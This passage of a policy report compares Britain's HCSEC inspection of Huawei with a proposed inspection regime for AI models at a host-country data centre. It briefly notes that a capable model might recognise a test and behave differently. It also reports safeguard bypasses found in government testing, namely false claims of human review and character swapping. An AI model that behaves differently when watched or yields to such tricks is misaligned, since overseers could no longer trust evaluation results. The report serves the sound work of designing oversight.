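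Binary equivalence is proof that the software running on a device comes from the source code that inspectors examined. To establish it, the inspectors build the software themselves from that source code, using the manufacturer's compilers, and compare the result with the binary on the device. The two files needn't match exactly, since a compiler may, for example, stamp each file with its creation time, but the manufacturer must be able to explain every difference. The Project Texas plan avoided the need for this comparison by having TikTok's American subsidiary and Oracle compile the software themselves.

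HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send all the code, and it did so within a year. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so HCSEC had been inspecting incomplete products for about seven years.

Having the full code wasn't enough, because Huawei couldn't reliably rebuild its own software. HCSEC's engineers found that Huawei's build computers still held leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers could produce different results from the same source code. By early 2018, after a great deal of work on four trial products, the engineers could repeatedly build only one, a piece of broadband equipment. No operator could install that version, because it depended on other software that British networks didn't have.

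The HCSEC Oversight Board then questioned whether there was any point in continuing. HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its whole build process. In 2019, however, HCSEC verified eight builds, and Huawei promised to make equivalence possible for every official release it sold to British operators from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last. It had wanted equivalence to be a routine result of how Huawei made software, but Huawei was treating it as a special project for one country.

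The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that even a perfect match doesn't show that software is secure. It shows only that the inspectors examined the right product. Without a match, their other findings may be about a different product. An AI host would have the same worry about whether the model serving its hospitals is the one its inspectors tested.

### What the inspectors found

Each annual report covers the previous calendar year. "Networks" in the table are solution evaluations.

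| Report | Evaluations completed | Main finding | Oversight Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 products, 3 networks | Builds not repeatable; important outside software close to losing support | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 products, 3 networks | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 products, 4 networks | Significantly more vulnerabilities and issues than the year before | Limited assurance |
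| 2021 | 24 products, 5 networks | No overall improvement in quality during 2020 | Phrase dropped; better assurance expected under a new law |

"Limited assurance" meant the board had limited confidence that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The board explicitly said the term did not mean that British networks had become less safe.

The last row shows the effect of the pandemic. HCSEC's 39 staff could do their core work only inside a secure building, and lockdowns kept many of them out. They still produced 30 reports in 2020, one of them a study of software quality. In 2019, when it had 39 staff at the end of the year, HCSEC completed 46 evaluations. A host can use that ratio, a little over one evaluation per person, as a rough guide to how many people thorough inspection takes.

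The rising number of flaws found is weak evidence that Huawei was getting worse, because HCSEC examined more products each year until 2020 and its tools improved. The NCSC attributed the 2019 increase to these changes and to a few very badly written components. Details of individual products are more informative, and the HCSEC Oversight Board gave many for a 4G base station.

One concerned OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library. When somebody finds a flaw in OpenSSL, a manufacturer has to update every copy in its products, so it should keep as few copies as possible. An early version of the base station software contained 70 complete copies, from four releases, and 304 partial ones. Huawei had cut this to six complete copies and 17 partial ones in a later version, but that version still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

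Another finding concerned functions that copy data from one place in memory to another. Unsafe versions may write past the end of the space set aside for the data, which attackers can exploit to take over a machine. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe versions, but on a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 per cent of calls to one common family of these functions went to unsafe ones. The inspectors also found that programmers had redefined some safe functions to run the unsafe versions while keeping the safe names, so the code appeared at a glance to follow the rules. The oversight board concluded that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

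Many Huawei products also ran on an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in one exposed the rest. The supplier was going to end mainstream support in 2020, long before the products would go out of use. Huawei began replacing the system 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to do. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this progress remarkable, given that engineers often had to visit the equipment in person during a pandemic.

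A case from 2019 shows how a repair could go wrong. HCSEC found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei supplied a fix on time, but it included a new command that switched off the product's backup defences. The board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". Huawei rewrote some of the code in 2020 and had fixed all these flaws by the end of that year.

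### Bad engineering or sabotage?

In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC attributed the defects, which many different attackers could exploit, to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.

That judgement deserves weight, because the NCSC had good reason to look for sabotage and better access than anyone else outside Huawei. It isn't conclusive, because a programmer can disguise a deliberate flaw as an ordinary mistake, and such a flaw is harder to spot in software that already has many mistakes. Still, none of the published reports describes a deliberate back door.

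HCSEC's engineers looked for flaws of every kind and found dangers that had nothing to do with Huawei's nationality. If British officials had wanted the centre only to catch Chinese spies, it would have found little in ten years. A host that inspects an American AI developer should also want its inspectors to look for every kind of flaw, not only signs of spying.

### How American sanctions undermined the inspections

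HCSEC's findings alone did not lead Britain to remove Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the NCSC still advised that operators could use Huawei equipment within limits, partly because HCSEC was there to examine it.

The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was listed too and had trouble getting some testing tools and equipment. The NCSC thought it could manage this.

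On 15 May 2020 the US government went much further. Its new rule required manufacturers anywhere in the world to get an American licence to make Huawei-designed chips for Huawei if they used controlled American technology, as almost all of them did. The NCSC thought Huawei could either rebuild its products around other companies' chips, which would be risky given its record with software, or develop chips and design tools without American technology, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". Either way, HCSEC would have to examine unfamiliar products as well as new tools, and it couldn't hire enough people to do both.

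The new American rule also seemed to forbid Huawei to send its products, designs and binaries to HCSEC, which made it harder for Britain, an American ally, to inspect Huawei. The NCSC wrote that, as things stood, Britain's whole strategy for managing the risk could not work under the sanction. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC got round this by moving HCSEC into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which wasn't on the Entity List.

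By then the government had changed its policy, announcing in July 2020 that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC opposed removing it from all networks at once. Britain had only one other established supplier of fibre broadband equipment, and the NCSC thought that replacing a large part of the national network in a hurry would be more dangerous than keeping the existing equipment.

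A host that inspects American AI systems would be exposed in a similar way. Its inspectors would need access to models and chips that the US government can put under export controls, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the host.

### The 2022 direction

The government's policy became legally binding only on 14 October 2022, the day after it sent the operators a designated vendor direction, an order about how they may use a particular supplier's products. The direction binds the operators, not Huawei. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the direction banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately and required operators to remove Huawei equipment from the core, the most sensitive part of a network, by the end of 2023. The government had first planned an earlier date for the core, but meeting it might have caused outages for a small number of operators.

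The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* gives several reasons for restricting Huawei. Chinese law can force companies to help the state, and American sanctions had made Huawei's products harder to check. Huawei also held an estimated 44 per cent of the market for full-fibre broadband equipment, so Britain risked becoming dependent on it. The direction also says that Huawei's products were of poor quality, citing the Oversight Board's reports from 2018 to 2021, evidence that Huawei itself had paid for.

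The direction also gave HCSEC a stronger role in the networks where Huawei could stay, such as fibre broadband, by making its evaluation a legal condition of use. From April 2023 operators could use the remaining equipment only if HCSEC had evaluated its risks and the operators reasonably considered it about as good and secure as other suppliers' equipment. The same applied to software updates, except emergency fixes. Before this, an operator could install a product and leave its evaluation until later, as happened with the text-message system. The new requirement came while the government was reducing the number of Huawei products for HCSEC to inspect.

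If HCSEC could no longer do the work, ministers could name a substitute. They expected that the operators would then have to evaluate the equipment themselves.

### What remains of HCSEC

The company that runs HCSEC still exists. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists it at an address in Banbury, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, which relays the official register, shows accounts for 2024 and a routine filing from December 2025. These records don't prove that the company still carries out inspections, but the 2022 direction should give its engineers work as long as Huawei equipment remains in British networks.

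The public can see much less of that work than before. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported, citing the Telegraph, that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided to withhold the next report after 2021. The government has since closed the oversight committee. The responsible department told TelcoTitans that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, but outsiders cannot check whether these are stronger. Operators without a seat on the board had relied on the published reports to understand their own risks.

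The legal powers may soon reach data centres. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that the government proposed to a cyber security bill in August 2026. Ministers could order companies in several sectors, including data centres, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable equipment they already have. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. These powers would let Britain make a data centre remove a product, but it would still need something like HCSEC to find out whether the product was dangerous.

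### Did inspection work?

The NCSC called the discovery of so many problems "an indication of the model working properly". Britain's operators knew the weaknesses of their Huawei equipment unusually well and could, for example, keep the weakest parts off the public internet. As far as the NCSC knew, the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported in 2019 had not been exploited in Britain. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that HCSEC reported to it.

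The argument that the regime failed rests on how long the underlying problems lasted. British officials first told Huawei in 2010 to keep proper track of the code and tools that go into each version of a product. HCSEC reported in 2016 that the company still wasn't doing so, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later HCSEC found the same problems across the company's products. In late 2018 the Oversight Board asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station, and extended the deadline twice. When the extended deadline passed, the NCSC still hadn't seen a credible plan.

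Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. The board described this as a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities". In 2019, a product that had already gone through the programme turned out to have serious vulnerabilities. But the programme was due to run until 2023, and the NCSC's technical director considered five years a best-case estimate. The published reports stop after 2020, so they can't show whether the programme succeeded.

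There is also no good comparison, because Britain set up no equivalent centre for Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, which it considered less of a risk. If 39 vetted engineers had spent ten years on another company's code, they would surely have found flaws too, though perhaps fewer and less basic ones. This gap is awkward because, under the 2022 direction, operators are meant to judge whether Huawei's equipment is as good as equipment that nobody has examined as closely.

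On balance, HCSEC was good at finding problems but had little power to make Huawei change. Huawei responded when the NCSC could point to a particular flaw and check the fix. Changing how its engineers worked around the world was a much larger demand, and Britain was only one of its markets. The Oversight Board couldn't supervise Huawei's reforms or tell operators to stop buying from Huawei. For most of HCSEC's existence, the strongest step the Board could take was to report that it had only "limited assurance".

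A host that copies HCSEC for AI should therefore decide, before the first inspection, what will happen if the inspectors find a serious flaw. At the 300-megawatt site, the agreement could bar the developer from loading a new model until it has fixed any such flaw and the inspectors have tested the fix. If the same kind of flaw appeared in three consecutive models, the developer would have to show how it had changed its development process before the host accepted a fourth.

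## Inspecting AI models and the computers that run them

At the 300-megawatt site, an HCSEC for AI would inspect the building and its access controls, the chips and what they are computing, the trained model, and the developer's safety procedures. HCSEC's engineers could read a product's source code, but AI inspectors would learn about a model mostly by using it.

### The building and its access controls

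The building is the easiest of the four to inspect. Inspectors can compare entry records with camera footage, list everyone who has an administrator account, and check that the network holding the model weights is separate from the office network. They can also hire people to try to break in.

Inspectors will find it much harder to establish whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service, because a failed break-in shows only that one team couldn't get in. RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that, as of September 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own dishonest employees. A host should ask for a more recent assessment. Inspectors in the host state also can't see how well the developer protects copies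 of the same weights in Texas.

### Counting the chips and checking what they do

With access to the site, inspectors could immediately start counting its 150,000 chips and filming the exits. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. The table lists the main proposals, with readiness estimates mostly from Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

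| Method | What it would show | Readiness, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and film the exits | The declared chips are still there | Ready |
| Have each chip report its location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| Send coded challenges to random chips | Whether a chip is busy, but not with what | Proposal only |
| Re-run a sample of declared jobs | Whether the company described its jobs truthfully | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
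| Slow the network links between groups of chips | The chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Probably feasible with small changes |
| Attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared job | One version might take under two years to design and test |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. But they were mainly imagining the United States and China checking on each other, with a whole government trying to cheat. A host dealing with a company that could lose its operating permit can probably accept weaker methods.

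Slower network links look especially promising as a way to hinder training while still letting chips answer users' questions. Groups of, for example, 128 chips could communicate freely within the group but only slowly with everything else. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while chips running a model to answer questions mostly send out text. A link limited to one megabyte a second could carry more than 100,000 words a second, but sending a terabyte of updates over it would take more than eleven days. The limit would also slow any attempt to steal the weights.

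Restricting chips to slow links works best at a site that only does inference. The developer at the 300-megawatt site also trains models, so it would have to exempt the chips it uses for training. The restricted chips could still do the part of training that consists of inference, but the slow links would leave them working with an outdated copy of the model.

Inspectors don't have to check every job. Under the earlier assumptions, the site has about 1.3 billion chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10^27 operations, which might require notice to the host, would use about 280 million of them. If inspectors can account for 80 per cent of the year's chip-hours, the rest are too few to hide such a run. (The developer could still spread the run over two years or several sites.)

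### Why reading the weights reveals so little

Programmers wrote each line of Huawei's code to do a particular job, and HCSEC's engineers could follow it and count the unsafe functions. A model's weights come from training instead, and usually no one can say what a single weight does. What the model has learned about poisons, for example, is spread across a huge number of weights. Someone who read one weight a second would need more than 30,000 years to read a trillion, and would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

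Interpretability researchers can detect some concepts inside a model, which may help inspectors who already have a particular suspicion. The researchers can't yet show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Inspectors who examine a model's file can reliably learn only its size, its format and whether it is identical to another file.

### What tests of behaviour can establish

Inspectors therefore give the model tasks and see what it does, which can produce findings as specific as HCSEC's. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes one case from Anthropic's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The work showed that users could get around a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then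 fixed these weaknesses.

Showing that a model is good enough takes many more tests than finding a flaw. Suppose the host allows at most one wrong drug dose in 500. To be 95 per cent confident that the model meets this threshold, inspectors need about 1,500 test cases without an error. A threshold of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases. The result applies only to patients like those in the test cases.

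Tests for dangerous abilities are less conclusive. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may be incapable, or the testers may have prompted it badly. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently than it would with real users. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. A host can still use such tests to justify stopping a model that performs alarmingly well, but it should give less weight to a reassuring result.

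Inspectors also need to test the model both with and without its safeguards. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed. Testing these models shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user can get the model to do.

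### Checking that users get the tested model

HCSEC struggled for years to match Huawei's software to the source code it had inspected. The basic comparison is much easier for AI models because inspectors can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a standard program calculates from files. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash.

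At the 300-megawatt site, a check could work like this:

1. Inspectors calculate the hash of the weights they test and record it.
2. The developer loads the approved weights onto its servers.
3. Inspectors arrive unannounced, choose servers at random and freeze them so that nobody can swap the weights.
4. They calculate the hash of the weights in use and compare it with the recorded one.

Hashing a terabyte at a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. If each server holds eight chips, the site has 18,750 servers. If one per cent of them were running a different model, checking 300 at random would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

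A mismatch can occur even if the developer hasn't cheated. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and split the file across several chips. Both steps change the hash, and comparing two hashes doesn't show whether the files differ by one weight or by all of them. Inspectors should therefore test the rounded version that users will get, and record a hash for each piece as the chips will hold it.

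They also need to trust whatever calculates the hash, because dishonest software could report the approved code while running something else. One answer is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can prove which code and weights it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggested using one for both testing and deployment. They expected basic versions to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

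### What a matching hash leaves out

Suppose the approved model gets one dose in 2,000 wrong when it can consult a drug database, but one in 100 wrong when it can't. If a hospital's connection to the database fails, its doctors are still using the same weights that passed the test, but the model makes twenty times as many mistakes.

The database is a tool, and tools are one of several parts of an AI service that are not in the weights. Another is the system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation, usually hidden from the user. Filters, which are separate programs that block some requests and answers, are a third. The developer can change any of these without changing the weights. It can also load a small file of extra weights on top of the original model, and the original file will still match.

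The host could require the developer to register the whole service: the weights and any additions, the system prompt, the filters and the permitted tools. Inspectors can hash most of these, but not a live web search, because its results change. They would have to test how the model handles bad search results instead.

Updates are the biggest practical problem, because a developer may need to change a filter within hours to stop an attack. HCSEC's regime made an exception for emergency fixes, and an inspection regime for AI should too. The developer could change the filter immediately, tell the inspectors the same day and re-run the dosing test overnight, but it would need approval before deploying new weights.

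A matching hash also doesn't show how a model is related to its other versions. If developers train some safeguards into the weights, the version without them is a different file with a different hash. Inspectors would need the developer's records to connect the two.

### The developer's safety procedures

Inspectors can find out whether the developer tested a model before releasing it, who read the results, and whether anyone overruled a warning. They need documents, computer logs and private interviews with staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and neither depends on new technology.

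*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the American advocacy group ARI, explains why governments need both model tests and examinations of company practice. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has done nothing about it, while examinations can reveal that the developer never ran the tests it promised. The plan would let private firms help check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but not whether those rules are good enough.

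The distinction matters because a company can write weak rules and follow them perfectly. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed annual audits, which would check whether a company follows its own safety framework but not whether its public reports omit anything important. Even sensible rules may not reduce harm much, and nobody has enough experience with frontier models to know which procedures do.

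Most of the documents and the people worth interviewing are at the developer's American headquarters, so the agreement would have to give the host's inspectors access to them, either there or remotely.

### Government testing so far

By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

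Forty assessments is an impressive number for a small office, but outsiders can't judge how thorough they were. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. (The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

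The White House had finalised its own voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It later refused to give key documents about the scheme to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice, as ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria.

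Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a longer public record. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it can't compel a company to share a model. That became a serious weakness in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company hadn't submitted a model.

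The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. British law would not stop the administration from asking again. The institute can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without anyone's permission, but to test the leading American models it depends on the developers and, evidently, on the US government.

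In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules. The government has moved towards such a right for particular harms. In 2025, it proposed letting ministers appoint "approved testers" to check whether models could produce child abuse imagery, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025).

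A broader clause followed in an October 2026 amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. More detailed rules would follow after consultation, so it's too early to say which description will prove more accurate.

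### Evaluators inside companies

Government testers usually see a finished or nearly finished model. An evaluator working inside the company could watch the training run, read the failed tests and notice when managers changed a deadline. ARI proposes a similar arrangement for the United States, with a permanent government team that would examine each developer's safety practices, based on the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest banks. It would cover models that companies use only internally, and developers could not opt out. Permanent examiners may become too friendly with the people they supervise, which is a familiar worry in banking, so a government should rotate them.

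OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make testing by CAISI mandatory before release. But as Khan notes, CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. CAISI might miss quite a few deadlines because its budget is $10 million. Anthropic's proposal from the same month would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

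OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX told the White House that they would each hire a private auditor by 31 December 2026 and set up internal teams to monitor model safety, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary and include no date by which the auditors must finish. ARI argues that no healthy market in independent AI verification exists yet, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

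A host state could ask to place its own evaluator at the developer's headquarters. The developer would probably resist, since a dozen other hosts might then ask for the same. Several hosts could share one evaluator, or accept reports from an American evaluator if the US government allowed it.

### Staff for the 300-megawatt site

HCSEC had 39 staff and completed a little over one evaluation per person in 2019. If the developer releases four major models a year, and inspectors test each for drug doses and the five kinds of danger in ARI's plan (weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control), they will do 24 evaluations a year. That would take about 20 people at HCSEC's pace. The other figures here are rougher guesses.

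| Task | Staff | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Building and access controls | 6 | Entry records, network logs, unannounced visits |
| Chips and their use | 8 | Job records, power and network data, the right to freeze servers |
| Model tests and hash checks | 20 | The model with and without safeguards, and chips to run it on |
| Developer's procedures | 6 | Internal documents, and interviews with staff at headquarters |

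At $250,000 a person, 40 people would cost $10 million a year, as much as the whole US centre receives. That is about 1 per cent of the value the site's chips lose each year under the earlier assumptions, so the host could reasonably charge the companies for it. Finding the people would be harder than paying them. The estimate of 20 model testers is the least certain. A thorough weapons test may take far longer than examining a telecoms product, but software could automate much of the dosing test.

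The host should require HCSEC's level of clearance only for people who work with a model without safeguards, or with weapons-related model tests based on secret intelligence. Khan warns that even the US government lacks workable arrangements for sharing such intelligence with model testers. A smaller country would face the same problem, and would also need the American developer to accept its clearances. If vetting takes about six months, as it did at HCSEC, the host must start recruiting well before the site opens. The host could save time by borrowing testers from other countries, since ten besides Britain have set up similar institutes.

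### How inspection could expose the weights

A team of forty inspectors gives a foreign intelligence service forty more people it could bribe or blackmail. The developer may also suspect that the host wants a copy of the model. A stolen model is more dangerous if it lacks the safeguards in the public version.

Most inspection work doesn't require a copy of the weights. Testers can send questions to a model that stays on the site's own servers, and a hash is useless to a thief because nobody can reconstruct the model from it. A few tests need more access, such as retraining a model slightly to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Inspectors could do this in a locked room at the site, on computers with no outside connection, with a developer's engineer present and rules that ensure neither side could take a drive out alone.

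The inspectors' notes also need protection. A list of phrases that defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals until the developer fixes the problem. As in HCSEC's regime, the host could keep the details private and publish a general account each year. It could also publish full error rates for uses such as drug dosing.

These precautions can't remove the risk, and they would make some tests slower. But inspectors who never hold a copy of the weights add much less risk than the developer's own engineers, many of whom need direct access. The host should refuse any arrangement that sends the weights to a government laboratory, even if the developer offers it, because the host would then have to protect the weights from every intelligence service that wanted them.

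## Reporting duties, site visits and penalties

Even forty inspectors can't watch everything at the 300-megawatt site, and much of what matters to the host happens at the developer's headquarters. The host would therefore depend on the companies to report their own problems, and would need site visits and penalties to keep them honest. American telecoms and investment officials have combined these tools for years, and their cases show where the combination fails and how little companies usually pay for a breach.

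### A Team Telecom letter, clause by clause

Marlink, a Texas-based company, sells satellite communications for use at sea and on land. When a Luxembourg company bought control of it in 2022, Marlink signed a letter of agreement with the Justice Department, and the FCC made compliance a condition of its licences. The letter is typical, according to Morgan Lewis' *First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026). Two of that paper's authors used to run the Justice Department office that handles such cases. An older letter, Channel 51's *Letter of Agreement* (2018), shows how officials word many of the same duties. Channel 51 was applying for radio licences and had no employees or equipment when it signed, so officials set their terms before there was a network to inspect.

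Marlink later got into trouble over a clause that requires it to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before giving a foreign employee access to American customer records, communications or network infrastructure. The department can object. Suppliers' staff may need approval too. Liberty Latin America's *LLA US Operations and Customer Data Schedule* (2021) requires the telecoms company's suppliers to send the US government each non-American worker's passport number, birthplace and home address, and to get approval before the worker has access.

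The data location clause is loose. Channel 51 agreed to "store or make available" its American records in the United States, so it could apparently keep them abroad as long as officials could get them in the United States. It must give 30 days' notice before changing the storage site and discuss any concerns in good faith, but officials have no explicit veto. Officials have much more power over equipment. Channel 51 must submit a list of its core equipment 180 days before installing it, and remove anything the department rejects. A host that wants to control where model weights are stored should copy the equipment clause.

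Channel 51 also can't give American records to a foreign government without the Justice Department's written consent or an American court ruling. A host country would like the same promise about American demands for its citizens' data, but a US court could order the developer to keep such a demand secret.

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary. Channel 51 must report within seven business days of discovering that someone deliberately gained unauthorised access to customer information. Liberty must report within 72 hours of learning of information that "reasonably indicates" unauthorised access, so it can't wait for an investigation to confirm the breach.

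Every year Channel 51 must report changes to its services, suppliers and foreign partners, and list everyone with access to call records. If nothing has changed, it must say so. This requirement is useful because a false statement is much easier to punish than silence.

Marlink's letter also provides for site visits. *Companies Will Feel The Weight Of Team Telecom Oversight*, an article from the law firm Wiley, warns that officials' requests for records can require days or weeks of work and visits can take key employees away from their jobs for several days. Officials are interested in suppliers, remote access, cybersecurity policies, and the location of equipment and data.

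The last element is a condition in the FCC licence itself, which makes any failure by Marlink to keep its commitments "grounds for declaring the authorization terminated without further action". The FCC can also seek a fine. Team Telecom can do neither by itself and has to persuade the FCC to act, whereas CFIUS can enforce its own agreements.

### How CFIUS checks compliance

The Treasury and at least one other department monitor each CFIUS agreement. They begin with a meeting to explain the terms, and the company writes a compliance plan that sets out how it will meet those terms, for example by naming who approves foreign visitors and who keeps the access logs. All agreements that took effect in 2025 have such a plan. The company then trains its staff and sends regular reports, and it must disclose any actual or suspected violation.

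Officials can inspect the company themselves or rely on outside auditors and third-party monitors, who often know the technology better and can start work quickly. According to CFIUS, the company's security officers and directors must be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present, which lets a worried security officer speak frankly.

Officials often don't fine a company for a violation. They can instead send a letter recording it, usually when the violation was the company's first, was accidental and was unlikely to do harm. They can count the letter against the company if it breaks the rules again. One company received a letter for failing to keep protected information on a separate network. For more serious violations, CFIUS can require a plan to fix the problem, make the company file its future deals with the committee for up to five years, go to court, or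 reopen the original approval.

### Why site visits fell by half

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, down from 242 a year earlier. Its monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025. They had made 79 in 2024 and 43 in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025). During visits, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records, and check physical and digital access controls. The committee disclosed no penalties for 2025, compared with five in 2024.

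Officials may simply be choosing their visits better. MLex (2026) calculates that visits averaged 47 a year over the five years to 2025, but only 39 excluding 2024, when the Biden administration was pushing for more compliance checks. The Trump administration prefers conditions that a company can complete within a set time, and wants to end old agreements that no longer serve a purpose. Colin Costello, a lawyer who once represented the intelligence agencies on CFIUS, calls these "zombie" agreements. Ending them would free officials to concentrate on riskier agreements.

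But visits fell by 49 per cent, from about one for every three agreements to one for every six, while the number of agreements fell by only 3 per cent. CFIUS also ended slightly fewer agreements in 2025 than in 2024 (23 against 25), so clearing away old agreements can't explain most of the drop in visits. In its report, CFIUS mentions considerable staff shortages and gaps in government funding, which seem a likelier cause than better targeting.

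A return to the earlier level is not very reassuring either. GAO, the audit office of Congress, made five recommendations to strengthen monitoring and enforcement, based on work it finished before the 2024 surge (GAO 2024). The Treasury agreed with all five.

The lack of penalties in 2025 is weaker evidence. Wiley describes a "less strident enforcement posture", but Costello expects the two administrations to punish violations in much the same way. Cases also take years. T-Mobile's violations ended in June 2021, but CFIUS didn't resolve the case until 2024.

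The figures suggest that oversight was weaker in 2025 than in 2024 but did not collapse. A host country that funded its inspectors through fees on the hyperscaler and the developer would not lose them whenever its parliament failed to pass a budget.

### The enforcement cases

T-Mobile paid $60 million, the largest penalty in CFIUS history. The company, which has a German parent, had signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and didn't report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60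 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024).

CFIUS didn't name the companies in its other 2024 cases. At one company, the majority shareholders had every independent director removed, which left the security director's seat empty and the board's security committee defunct. The penalty was $8.5 million. In another case, the companies hadn't moved sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary as promised. They agreed to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its stake in the subsidiary.

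Liberty Latin America bought telecoms operations in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands in 2020. In January 2023 hackers broke into a supplier that held customer data from the previous owner. Liberty assumed that the previous owner would report the breach for both companies. According to National Law Review's *Data Security Is National Security* (2024), Liberty therefore notified the Justice Department only about seven weeks later, although its letter allowed 72 hours. The FCC (2024) settled the case for $100,000.

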